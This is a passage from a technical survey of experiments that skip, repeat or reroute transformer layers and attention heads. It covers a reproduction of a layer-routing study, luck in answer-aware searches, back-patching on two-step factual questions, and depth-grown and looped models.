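Westerhoff and colleagues also found a problem with answer format in the DART-Math tests. The prompt asked the model to put its final answer in a box and showed a box containing the word "ANSWER". In their prompt tests, Qwen3-8B copied that word 44% of the time instead of giving an answer. Qwen2.5-3B usually began to reason and ran out of tokens before it wrote a box. The scoring program marked both kinds of response wrong.

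Adding one worked example, "What is 1+1?", to the prompt almost eliminated both failures. Westerhoff and colleagues then compared the router with a fixed program, which they chose using separate validation questions and applied to every test question at a given level. They used the original search and reconstructed the original data. The table gives the results at the easiest level, with the range over three runs of the search.

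| Model and prompt | Standard pass (%) | Change with router (points) | Change with fixed program (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original prompt | 0.9 | +1.1 to +7.4 | +34.3 to +43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, worked example added | 54.2 | −3.9 to −2.1 | −3.7 to −2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, original prompt | 42.8 | −6.9 to +1.6 | +6.7 to +9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, worked example added | 65.8 | −15.9 to −1.1 | −4.6 to −1.6 |

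With the original prompt, the fixed program beat the router in every run. Both improved on the unmodified model only on questions where it had copied the placeholder or left out the box. Once the worked example had corrected the format, neither beat the standard pass. The example alone helped far more than the router did.

A fixed program also seemed to help Qwen3-32B, by 7 to 18 points at all but the easiest level, even with the worked example. This model often started to reason and hit the 50-token limit before answering, and the fixed program made it write its answer first. At the fourth level, the fixed program raised the model's score from 16.6% to 33.4%, but the unmodified model scored 57.6% with a 512-token limit. Sukthanker and Cameron had found a similar problem with unfinished answers when they tested loops.

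Format problems do not explain everything in the original paper. Westerhoff and colleagues measured scores for the unmodified Qwen2.5-3B that were well below the published ones. They also found no gain from the router on LLaMA-3.2-3B or Qwen1.5-MoE, neither of which had a serious format problem, so the gains that Li and colleagues report for those two models remain unexplained.

### Why the router falls back on the standard pass

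In Westerhoff and colleagues' main tests, which used their own search and the corrected prompt, the router ranked the standard pass first for every question and every model, even though the standard pass made up only 2–7% of the programs in the training data.

The router can end up with the standard pass because it picks the most common choice at each layer. Suppose ten programs solve a question, and each skips a different layer. Each of those layers is skipped by only one program and kept by the other nine, so the router keeps them all and runs the standard pass, which is not one of the ten. In the real training data, 80–90% of the layer labels were "keep".

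The original search happened to avoid this for most models because it began every question with the same random seed. It therefore tried the same edits first each time, and a few of them dominated the training data. For Qwen3-8B at the easiest level, the most common valid program covered 60.7% of the questions, compared with 0.9% when each question had its own seed. Routers trained on the original data mostly switched between the standard pass and one dominant edit, but this did not make them better at choosing.

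Westerhoff and colleagues also tried penalising the router for keeping layers. With the strongest penalty, the router for Qwen3-8B changed the route for 36% of the easiest test questions. These changes corrected six wrong answers and made 43 correct answers wrong.

### Finding the right answer by luck

Ng picked his best block from thousands of settings, so its success was partly luck, but he had to use the same block for every question. A search that knows the answers can pick a different route through the layers for each question, including routes that produce the right answer by luck.

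Suppose a question has four options, the right answer is C, and the unmodified model chooses A. If an altered program picks an option at random, it has a one in four chance of being right. After $n$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one was right is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^n$$

If each program guessed independently among four options, the chance that at least one was correct would be 76% after 5 attempts, 94% after 10 and 99.7% after 20. Real programs share most of their layers and often give the same answer, so the search may need more attempts. It can also succeed without random guessing. If four altered programs always answered A, B, C and D respectively, every question would have a valid program, even though none of the four used the question.

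The 2025 results on the ARC science questions look very much like this. The six unmodified models scored between 24.8% and 76.0% on the easier set, where guessing gives about 25%. After the search, all six scored 95.8% on that set and 97.4–98.2% on the harder one. If the search had uncovered hidden ability, the models that were better to begin with should have kept some of their lead, and the models should have scored higher on the easier set. Li and colleagues nevertheless present these results as evidence that rearranging layers improves a model's ability to generalise.

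A lucky correct answer is less likely in maths problems without answer options, but it can still happen over many attempts. If each altered program has a 1% chance of hitting the right number, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts will succeed. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the search corrected 64% of wrong answers that were close or clearly related to the right one, compared with 41% of unrelated ones. They take this as a sign that programs mostly make small adjustments to answers the model has nearly reached. But random disturbance would give the same pattern, since it is more likely to change 13 into 12 than 400 into 12.

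### Controls for luck

To test for luck directly, Westerhoff and colleagues searched for programs for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. They took 6,866 questions that the standard pass had got wrong and the search had corrected, shuffled the options, and reran the same programs. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 17.7%. Shuffling hardly changed the unmodified model's accuracy on the whole benchmark, which went from 42.2% to 41.9%.

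A fairer comparison uses only the questions that the unmodified model originally got wrong. After the answer options were shuffled, it got 21.3% of these right because the new order changed some of its choices. The correcting programs did slightly worse on almost the same questions, so on this benchmark the search had mostly found programs that happened to choose the right letter.

A router trained on these programs again put the standard pass first for every question. With five attempts per question, it reached 62.5%, compared with 43.9% for the standard pass alone and an average of 45.3% for five random programs. But it selected the same five programs for every question: the standard pass and four programs that each skipped four layers. Three of those four each gave one particular letter for most questions. Skipping layers 20 to 23, for example, made the model answer C 76% of the time.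 When Westerhoff and colleagues replaced the four altered programs with the fixed answers A, B, C and D, the score was 62.8%, so the router's advantage over random programs did not depend on matching programs to questions.

The researchers tested how fragile the corrections were on the maths problems by taking programs that corrected a wrong answer with at least two edits and undoing one edit at a time. The answer became wrong again in 45% of cases for Qwen3-32B and 67% for Qwen1.5-MoE, with the other four models in between. These rates varied little with problem difficulty.

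This test cannot separate lucky corrections from real computations that need both edits, because both should fail when one edit is removed. It also covers only the 18,000 or so of the 317,000 correcting programs in each run for which the search had already tried a version with one edit fewer. The search is more likely to extend programs that have worked, so these versions may be right more often than usual, and the true failure rate could be higher. Changing the numbers in a problem and running the same program again would be more informative, because only a program that had improved the calculation should often still help.

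### Short lists of programs

The reproduction's most promising result came from using the same list of programs for every question. Westerhoff and colleagues ranked programs by how many of 1,500 maths problems they had solved at each level, then ran the top 100 on 500 new problems. Averaged over all models and levels, at least one of the 100 was right on 71% of the new problems, compared with 28% for the standard pass. The ranking did not use the new problems, so no program was on the list because it happened to suit one of them.

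With 100 attempts at each problem, a model has many chances to succeed by luck, so the gap between 28% and 71% exaggerates what the programs add. A fairer comparison gives each method five attempts. The five best programs solved 43% of the new problems, while five randomly sampled answers from the unmodified model solved 37%, and the programs were ahead for every model and level. Changing the route therefore produced a more useful variety of answers than sampling did, but the advantage was much smaller than the searches suggested. Neither study compared its full search with the same number of sampled answers.

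Apart from Qwen3-32B with its unfinished answers, no single edit on these lists solved clearly more problems than the standard pass, though different edits solved different problems. For Qwen3-8B at the second level, each of the top 25 programs, apart from the standard pass, changed one block. These blocks were spread over much of the model, but most were outside the areas around layers 6 and 25, where Westerhoff and colleagues' map of the same model had shown boundaries.

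Li and colleagues describe the layers as a library of functions that a program can call as needed. The lists partly support this description, since many blocks can be skipped or repeated and the model still solves problems. But the functions in a library would also have predictable uses, so that the content of a question could indicate which block to repeat, and none of the routers in the reproduction learned such a rule. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, a follow-up from October 2026, keeps the same kind of program and examines how well a router can choose without any training.

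## Reconnecting single components instead of whole layers

Researchers have also tried changes much smaller than a layer program, such as rerunning some layers for a single token or adjusting a few attention heads, the units that run in parallel in a layer's attention part. When the change is small enough, they can often identify what information moved and test their explanation of why the change helped.

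### Questions that need two facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon is called the bridge entity because he connects the two facts. Models often complete a separate prompt about each fact correctly but get the combined prompt wrong. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters.

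They built 82,020 two-step questions from the database Wikidata. For each model, they removed questions it could still answer when the subject (such as "Imagine") or the first relation (such as "the performer of") was left out, because it might be answering those by association. They counted a wrong answer as a two-step failure only if the model answered both steps correctly when asked separately. This left 202 to 595 failures per model.

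To find where a model identifies Lennon, Biran and colleagues copied the hidden state at "Imagine" into a different prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. This method, called Patchscopes, recovered the bridge entity (here, Lennon) in 41–78% of cases, mostly from early layers. The final answer usually appeared later, at the last token of the question. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. The researchers suggest that a model sometimes identifies Lennon too late for the remaining layers to look up his spouse.

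Their timing data support this only weakly. The delay was 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures. Patchscopes also recovered the correct final answer from the last token in 33–65% of failures. Either the model had found Yoko Ono and then given another answer, or running the state through more layers in Patchscopes completed the lookup.

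### Copying a late state into an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues tested their explanation by giving the early layers a second chance, a method they call back-patching:

1. Run the model on the question and save one token's hidden state at a late layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same question again, but at an earlier layer, such as layer 8, replace that token's state with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers run normally and generate an answer.

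In this example, the token goes through layers 9 to 20 twice, so back-patching is naive repetition of a block for one token. The researchers tried back-patching separately on the last token of the first step ("Imagine") and the last token of the question ("is"). They searched over pairs of layers and counted a failure as corrected if any pair produced the right answer.

| Model | Failures tested | Corrected by a patch at "Imagine" | Corrected by a patch at "is" |
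|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some of these corrections may be luck, as in the searches for layer programs. A random change is unlikely to produce "Yoko Ono" unless she was already the model's second choice, in which case any patch that weakened the first choice would be enough. Biran and colleagues controlled for shortcuts and missing knowledge, but they report no comparison with random vectors or with states from unrelated questions. They also report that 100% of the questions the model had originally answered correctly stayed correct, but because a question counts as correct if any pair works, this means only that each one had at least one harmless patch.

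The layers where the patches worked provide better evidence. In Llama 2 13B, patches at the last token worked most often when they moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as the explanation predicts. However, even a random change to an early layer has more later layers in which to alter the answer. *Auto-Patching* (2025) kept the source and target layers five apart and found that accuracy peaked when the copied state came from layers 10 to 12.

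*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes an experiment that copied states from a run with written reasoning into the same layer of a run that answered directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding noise to the direction of the copied state reduced the success rate from 100% to 21% at the strongest setting. The same control for back-patching would show how many corrections depend on what the state contains.

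A successful patch does not establish that information arrived too late, as results from models that also process images show. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) copied image-token states from late layers into earlier ones, which raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average and closed about a third of the gap between visual and text versions of the same tasks. But *Process then Retrieve* (2026) also improved the results of two models by copying image states from early or middle layers into later ones. Copying in that direction gives the image tokens less processing, so too little processing cannot explain the improvement.

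*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) explains the success of back-patching differently. It proposes that the early layers recall facts related to the question with varying strength, and later layers select an answer from them. Putting a late state into an early layer would then make the model more likely to recall the second fact, even if it never performs the two steps in strict order. Back-patching should help under both explanations, so its success doesn't show which is right.

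### Training a link from later layers to an earlier one

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) partly disputes the idea that the second step starts too late. It uses a different word order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". A decoder-only model cannot use later words, so its state at "mother" is the same whether or not "spouse" follows. In the upper layers, that state already favours "Maria", the name of Mozart's mother.

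On 568 questions in which all three entities were people, Llama 2 7B chose the right person (Leopold, in the example) 52.3% of the time and the bridge entity (Maria) 42.4% of the time. In the failures, the last token drew more strongly on the upper-layer state at "mother". This information arrived around layer 28 and activated some knowledge about Maria's spouse in the last few layers, but it raised the score of "Maria" even more. On this account, the second step does take place, but the bridge entity still scores higher than its result.

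Yu and colleagues then trained a connection that would bring the information back earlier. The model first runs normally and stores its hidden states. An added attention part at a low layer, usually layer 6, then reads the stored states of all tokens from that layer upwards:

$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(h_sW^q)(h_tW^k)^\top}{\sqrt{d'}}\right)h_tW^vW^o$$

Here $h_s$ contains the states at the low layer and $h_t$ those from the higher layers. The four $W$ matrices are new weights, and $d'$ is the size of the added attention. The softmax determines how much each stored state contributes. The model adds the result $B$ to the residual stream at the low layer and runs forward again. Unlike back-patching, this method learns which states to bring back and works on a new question without being given the answer.

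In a small model trained from scratch to add two-digit numbers, the connection raised the accuracy of a single layer from 83.8% to 93.8%, slightly higher than an ordinary two-layer model's 92.5%. Yu and colleagues also trained the connection in four existing models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on Biran and colleagues' two-step questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, and from 6.5–8.8% to 37.0–42.7% in the other three.

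For the Mozart question, the trained connection mainly carried the state at "mother" from layers 27 to 30 back to the last token at layer 6, as the researchers had predicted. But this is a single example, and the large gains partly reflect training on each kind of task. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, all four models scored between 86% and 88% after training, and the 3-billion-parameter model did as well as the larger Llamas. Such similar scores suggest that training may have taught them something about the test itself.

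The main comparison does not include a model with the same training and a similar number of added weights but no backward connection. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) suggests that this control could matter. Small trained corrections to the weights, called LoRAs, improved performance on the multi-step questions in MuSiQue, and correcting only the early layers kept most of the gain. A LoRA does not connect later layers to earlier ones, so better early processing can help even without a second pass.

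Models trained to run their layers several times provide another test. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026), two such models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, answered nearly every one-step question after their first pass but failed on 42% and 35% of the two-step ones. The facts were in the prompt, so these failures did not come from missing knowledge. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that a small looped model combined the two facts on its second pass. It still failed on some new combinations, even though the bridge entity (the answer to the first step, such as Lennon) was available before that pass began. Identifying the bridge entity too late can therefore explain only part of the problem.

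### Attention heads that serve two tasks

Back-patching copies a token's entire state, so it can't show which part matters. Individual attention heads are easier to study, because researchers can see which tokens a head attends to and measure which words its output makes more likely.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first gives the model a sentence about Matthew and Robert that ends "Robert gave a ring to", and the model should continue with "Matthew". The second gives it a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and a question about the colour of one of them. The model always preferred the right name but chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time.

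They traced the heads involved by path patching. This method replaces one head's output with the output it gave on a slightly different prompt, then measures the effect on the answer or on a chosen group of later heads. For the names, the model works roughly as follows:

1. Some heads detect that "Robert" has appeared before.
2. Three **inhibition heads** use this signal to tell later heads to ignore "Robert".
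3. **Mover heads** attend to the remaining name, "Matthew", and copy it to the output.
4. A **negative mover head** attends to the repeated name and lowers its score.

In the colour task, many of the same heads detect the repeated object and copy a colour, but three "content gatherer" heads, which pass on the identity of the object in the question, replace the inhibition heads. Among the most important heads for each task, 25 of 32 were shared.

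The three inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, so they gave no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues made them act as they do in the name task by forcing them and the negative mover head, at the last token, to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy on the colour task |
|---|---|
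| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads to the wrong answers, so the model did not become better at solving the task by itself. Most of the gain from the negative mover head is unsurprising, since that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative. If they work as they do in the name task, adjusting them should change what the mover heads attend to, and it did. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

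This is good evidence that one group of heads can do the same job in two different tasks, but weaker evidence that models are built from a small set of such parts. GPT-2 Medium used 18 components to pick a year later than a given one, and only 4 of them also served the colour task. The two original tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the heads in the larger models still copied words, so the function may persist even when different heads perform it.

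Later results are more mixed. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that models with about a billion parameters differed in which heads they used for the name task, and even in which type of attention pattern mattered. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) searched for the heads that make a model repeat words from its prompt. It found different sets of heads for different kinds of questions, but the sets shared some heads that also worked on other kinds of questions.

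A head that several tasks share may do nothing specific to them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined three shared heads in Llama 3.2 3B. One gave 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text marker as to the prompt itself. The other two attended to relevant words regardless of the task, which looks more like reuse of a general skill.

### Narrow channels between heads

How does an inhibition head tell a mover head in a later layer what to ignore? Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the signal in the weights of GPT-2 Small. The stream in this model has 768 dimensions, but each head works in only 64. A standard method called singular value decomposition splits the matrix $W$ that describes what a head reads and writes into 64 components:

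$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\,u_iv_i^\top$$

Each component reads the stream along one direction and writes along another, with strength $s_i$. To measure how well the output of one component or head, $W_1$, matches what a later head, $W_2$, reads, Merullo and colleagues used a score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced:

$$\frac{\|W_1W_2\|_F}{\|W_1\|_F\,\|W_2\|_F}$$

The double bars denote the overall size of a matrix. Scores for whole heads were too noisy to identify the known connections, but scores for single components were much clearer. One component of an inhibition head in layer 8 matched a mover head in layer 9 with a score five standard deviations above the average for that inhibition head's components. Similarly, a layer 3 head that detects repeated words was connected to an inhibition head in layer 7 through two components.

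The researchers then tested these channels by deleting single components from the weights. Removing the best-matching component of an inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for the right name by 7–14%, although for one of the four inhibition heads it had little effect. They also replaced an inhibition head's output with the direction that the component writes, scaled by a chosen amount. A large value of one sign made the mover head avoid the first name, and a large value of the opposite sign made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. The signal therefore indicates a position in the text, regardless of which name is there.

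An edit like this can be misleading if it activates a path that the model does not normally use. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the inhibition signals between pairs of nearly identical prompts. The swap removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name, while a baseline direction from earlier work did not reduce it at all. But the model switched to the other name only 35% of the time, so the swap mostly removed the preference without reversing it.

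The channel also helped explain why the model does worse on longer lists. In the "laundry list" task, a prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. One component could direct the mover head only to the first or last object, but three together, from three inhibition heads, could direct it to any object on a short list. When the researchers varied the three signals, each list position corresponded to its own region of the three-dimensional space. With about ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented.

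The researchers again used the correct answer, this time to set the three signals to the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects, and to about 51% with eight, roughly what the unaltered model achieved with four. The gain confirms that the channel controls which object the model picks, and suggests that the model often fails because it does not set the channel correctly.

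Merullo and colleagues found a similar channel in Pythia-160M, and much larger models show signs of narrow channels too. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) studied heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama that pick out list items of a requested kind. Using only the important components of those heads scored 0.766 on the study's measure of causal effect, compared with 0.811 for the components of all heads before layer 52. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that a few components usually accounted for where GPT-2's heads attended in the name task.

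### Checking what a second pass carries

Benchmark scores for a repeated block, such as Ng's, cannot show which of its parts helped, but the experiments on attention heads test more specific predictions. Merullo and colleagues' explanation would have failed if the inhibition heads had raised the score of the right colour without changing where the mover heads attended. However, the researchers used the correct answer to set the signal, while a repeated block can run on new questions without being given the answer.

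Researchers could check back-patching in a similar way, by copying the late state at "Imagine" into a question about a song by another performer. If the state carries Lennon's identity and the early layers use it to look up his spouse, the answer should change to "Yoko Ono". A patch that merely disturbs the original answer should rarely produce that name.

The colour task also suggests a way to test block repetition. Merullo and colleagues speculate that GPT-2 Medium's inhibition heads fail because they run before the model has fully determined which object the question is about, and that a second pass might help. The content gatherer heads are in layers 11 and 12, with a weaker one in layer 13. The inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. Running layers 11 to 13 twice would therefore give the inhibition heads the completed signal without anyone supplying the answer. If the explanation is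 right, the inhibition heads should attend more to the wrong colours on the second pass, and the mover heads should attend less to those colours.

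## How training decides whether blocks can be reused

During training, an ordinary language model runs each layer only once per pass, so any ability to work with repeated layers is a by-product. Researchers can also train models to reuse or skip layers. Some duplicate layers partway through training, some run the same layers several times from the start of training, and others leave layers out at random. Comparing these models with ordinary ones shows how much a model's tolerance for skipped, reordered or repeated layers depends on its training.

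### Growing a model from the middle

A depth-grown model starts with a few layers and gains more during training. MIDAS, a method Saunshi and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts with a block of four layers. After each stage, it inserts a copy of the middle block next to the original. The two blocks start out identical, but their weights diverge as training continues.

When the number of blocks is even, no block sits exactly in the middle, so MIDAS copies the one just before the midpoint. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* introduces a variant, LIDAS, that copies the four layers around the exact midpoint. The table shows both methods as a model grows from 8 layers to 12.

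| Method | Order of layers just after copying |
|---|---|
| MIDAS | 0-1-2-3-0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7 |
| LIDAS | 0-1-2-3-4-5-2-3-4-5-6-7 |

At that moment, the LIDAS model is the eight-layer model with layers 2 to 5 repeated unchanged, or (2, 6) in Ng's notation. Unlike Ng's frozen models, a grown model can then adapt to the repeated layers. This happens five times as the model grows to 24 layers.

Each stage lasts longer than the one before. With $k$ stages and $T$ training steps to divide between them, stage $i$ gets

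$$T_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + k}\,T$$

A 24-layer model goes through six stages in its first 170,000 steps, then trains at full depth for another 30,000. Its average depth over the whole run is about 18 layers, so growing it takes about 77% of the usual training computation.

The researchers trained models with 360 million parameters on about 200 billion tokens, and models with 1.7 billion parameters on about 400 billion. The "reasoning primitives" in the table are small synthetic tasks, such as continuing a repeated list of words or tracing a variable's value through several assignments.

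| 1.7B models, 24 layers | Ordinary | MIDAS | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new text | 1.96 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Factual questions (F1 score) | 18.6 | 18.5 | 19.1 |
| Maths word problems (%) | 13.8 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
| Reasoning primitives (%) | 34.8 | 40.9 | 47.3 |

Growing the models improved their reasoning scores but not their text prediction. The smaller model, however, scored slightly worse on the primitives with MIDAS than with ordinary training. The researchers link the gains to the grown models' heavier use of their later layers, but their own results weaken that link. The normalisation change that Sun and colleagues proposed for the curse of depth raised the larger model's score on the primitives to 44.4%, higher than with MIDAS, without making the model use its later layers more.

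### Blocks that can change places

To test how much the order of layers matters, the researchers swapped neighbouring runs of one, two, four or eight layers, keeping the order within each run. All the models tolerated single swaps outside the first layers. As the runs got longer, the ordinary model deteriorated quickly, while the grown models lost relatively little with runs of up to four layers. When the researchers swapped runs of eight layers in the middle, the grown models still did better than guessing, but the ordinary model did not.

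Garcia pointed out that swapping two parts can be harmless simply because they do nearly the same thing. After training, the MLP weights of different blocks still resembled one another in the grown models, whereas their similarity was close to zero in the ordinary model. The grown blocks can probably be swapped because they have similar functions, so these swaps are poor evidence that each block has a distinct function.

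The layers within a grown block have different roles, which recur every four layers. Attention adds least to the residual stream in a block's first layer and most in its last. Skipping the second layer disturbs later processing most, and the third responds directly to the output of almost every earlier layer. Reversing four consecutive layers harmed the grown models far more than swapping whole runs of layers did. The damage was always substantial when the reversal started at layer 6, 10 or 14, where it mixed the end of one block with the start of the next. Reversing later layers did much less harm to the ordinary model.

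Ng proposed this recipe-like structure for ordinary models, but the evidence for it is better in the grown models, where the block boundaries are known in advance because the training procedure created them.

### Repeating a grown block

If growing a model amounts to repeating a block and then training, a grown model might also still work when a block is repeated again after training. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Growing to Looping* by running four-layer blocks of the frozen 1.7B models extra times. On a task that involves copying a list of real words, repeating a middle block raised the grown models' accuracy, at most doubling it. The ordinary model, with the same architecture and training data, rarely improved.

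One extra pass brought most of the gain, and two usually gave the highest score, but more than two often lowered it. The other primitives showed the same pattern, though the gains were smaller for some. Doubling the score is less impressive than it sounds, because MIDAS and LIDAS had scored only 24.6% and 31.0% on this task in the earlier paper, and guessing gets 10%. Copying words is also a narrow skill, and "up to twice" describes the best block rather than a typical one.

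Still, this comparison isolates the effect of training better than Ng's experiments could. A likely explanation for the gain is that each middle block in a grown model learned to process the output of a near-copy of itself, so its own output is a more familiar input. The residual stream alone cannot explain the gain, because the ordinary model has one too.

### Looping from the start

Throughout training, a looped model applies the same weights several times in each forward pass. The largest example here is Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained on 7.7 trillion tokens (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). Its two versions, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, both run their whole stack of layers four times.

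During training, the unembedding makes a prediction after every pass, and a small gate estimates the probability $p(t)$ that the model should stop after pass $t$. For each token, training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} p(t)\,\ell_t - \beta H(p)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the prediction error after pass $t$, and $H(p)$ measures how evenly the gate spreads its probabilities. Later passes usually predict better, so without the second term the gate would always select the last one. This training makes each pass's output usable both as a final prediction and as the input to another pass. Ordinary training doesn't require a middle block's output to be usable in either way.

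Zhu and colleagues report that the two versions match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Looping saves memory more than computation, because four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take roughly as much work as one pass through 5.6 billion. They also found that looped and ordinary models both store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They think looping helps a model combine facts rather than store more of them.

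Kapl and colleagues compared smaller looped models with ordinary ones on the same data. All four models in the table have the same layer width.

| Layers | Layer passes per token | Factual questions (F1) | Maths word problems (%) | Reasoning primitives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ordinary | 24 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| 12 ordinary | 12 | 17.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| 12, all run twice | 24 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
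| 12, middle four run four times | 24 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 39.9 |

Running all 12 layers twice raised the score on the primitives but lowered the other two scores, even though it doubled the computation. Looping only the middle four layers worked better overall, but still left the model far behind the 24-layer one on maths problems. The primitives are a doubtful measure of the benefits of depth, since the ordinary 12-layer model did as well on them as the ordinary 24-layer one.

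Training a model to loop does not make it tolerant of other changes. Kapl and colleagues also trained a four-layer model that runs through its layers six times. Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle of its 24 steps did much more damage than the same swap in an ordinary or grown model, although swapping two complete passes would change nothing, because both use the same weights. Adding separate opening and closing layers, as in the table's last row, restored the usual tolerance of single swaps.

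A looped model may not even work well with a different number of passes than it was trained with. Piterbarg, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage*, trained small models to memorise facts about invented people, using one, two, four or eight passes through a middle block. Each model recalled the most facts when it ran about as many passes as in training, and recall dropped sharply as the number moved further from that.

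Geiping and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2025 with Huginn, a recurrent-depth model, by choosing the number of passes at random for each training step. Piterbarg and colleagues found that this variation is unnecessary for most of training. They trained a model of about a billion parameters on 10.5 billion tokens, using four passes for the first 67% or 80% of training and then a random number from 1 to 16. Compared with varying the number throughout, this reduced training computation by 31–37% and raised the prediction error by less than 1%.

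In the memory test, the same kind of schedule kept recall near its maximum for up to 64 passes, four times the largest number used in training. The model might keep doing useful work on each pass, or it might reach a state that further passes barely change. Piterbarg and colleagues say they cannot determine which from their recall curves.

### Converting an ordinary model

Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so several groups have instead converted ordinary pretrained models into looped ones. *Retrofitted recurrence*, a 2025 method by McLeish and colleagues, gradually raises the average number of passes through the looped layers during further training. *Encode, Think, Decode*, a method from the same year by Koishekenov and colleagues, loops a block of middle layers.

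Kapl and colleagues used the second approach during the last 15% of training, which covered about 60 billion tokens for a 1.7B model and included extra maths text. They trained each model with and without one additional pass through a four-layer block, so the effect of the loop can be separated from that of the extra maths text.

| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Before | Maths text only | Maths text and extra pass |
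|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, layers 8–11 repeated | 2.4 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| LIDAS, layers 8–11 repeated | 5.6 | 13.3 | 17.4 |
| Looped model, one more pass than before | 2.7 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the maths text. The ordinary model's extra gain of two points is about 26 questions out of 1,319, and LIDAS gained twice as much. An ordinary model can therefore learn to use a repeated block, but a grown model seems better suited to it. The extra pass adds about a sixth to the computation per token. This comparison doesn't show whether that computation would help more if used elsewhere, which is the second of the two tests Sukthanker and Cameron proposed.

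Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals*, changed what each pass receives. They split an ordinary model into opening layers, a core containing the middle half of the layers, and closing layers. In a normal loop, the core's second pass starts from the residual stream that the first pass left behind, in which all earlier updates have merged into one sum. Loop Residuals keeps the outputs of the core's blocks separate. Each attention part and MLP in the core then receives a weighted average of these outputs:

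$$x = \sum_s \alpha_s v_s, \qquad \alpha_s \propto \exp\left(q \cdot k_s + q' \cdot k'_s\right)$$

Here $v_s$ is an earlier output, $k_s$ is a normalised copy of it, and $k'_s$ is a learned label identifying the block and pass that produced it. The learned vectors $q$ and $q'$ determine which outputs a part draws on.

The label is necessary because the same block produces similar outputs on successive passes, which the model could hardly distinguish using $k_s$ alone. The model also tended to bypass the extra passes when it could draw on all the earlier ones. The weight on the route through every pass fell from 33.7% with three passes to 0.05% with seven. Loop Residuals therefore lets each part draw only on the current pass, the previous one and the output of the opening layers.

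Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 3.1 billion tokens of maths and code conversations, about 1/2,500 as many as Ouro was trained on. They rebuilt eight other loop designs on the same model and trained them on the same data. Without a loop, the trained model averaged 43.2% on seven maths and programming benchmarks.

| Average score with a loop (%) | Twice the computation | Four times the computation |
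|---|---|---|
| Ouro's design | 42.9 | 42.3 |
| Huginn's design | 49.0 | 51.8 |
| Loop Residuals | 55.8 | 57.8 |

Huginn's design and Loop Residuals both repeat the middle half of the layers, and they repeat it the same number of times when given equal computation. So at twice the computation, looping with the usual connection added 5.8 points, and the new connection added another 6.8. Ouro's design brought no gain, so a loop that works when a model trains with it from the start may not work when added to a model already trained without it.

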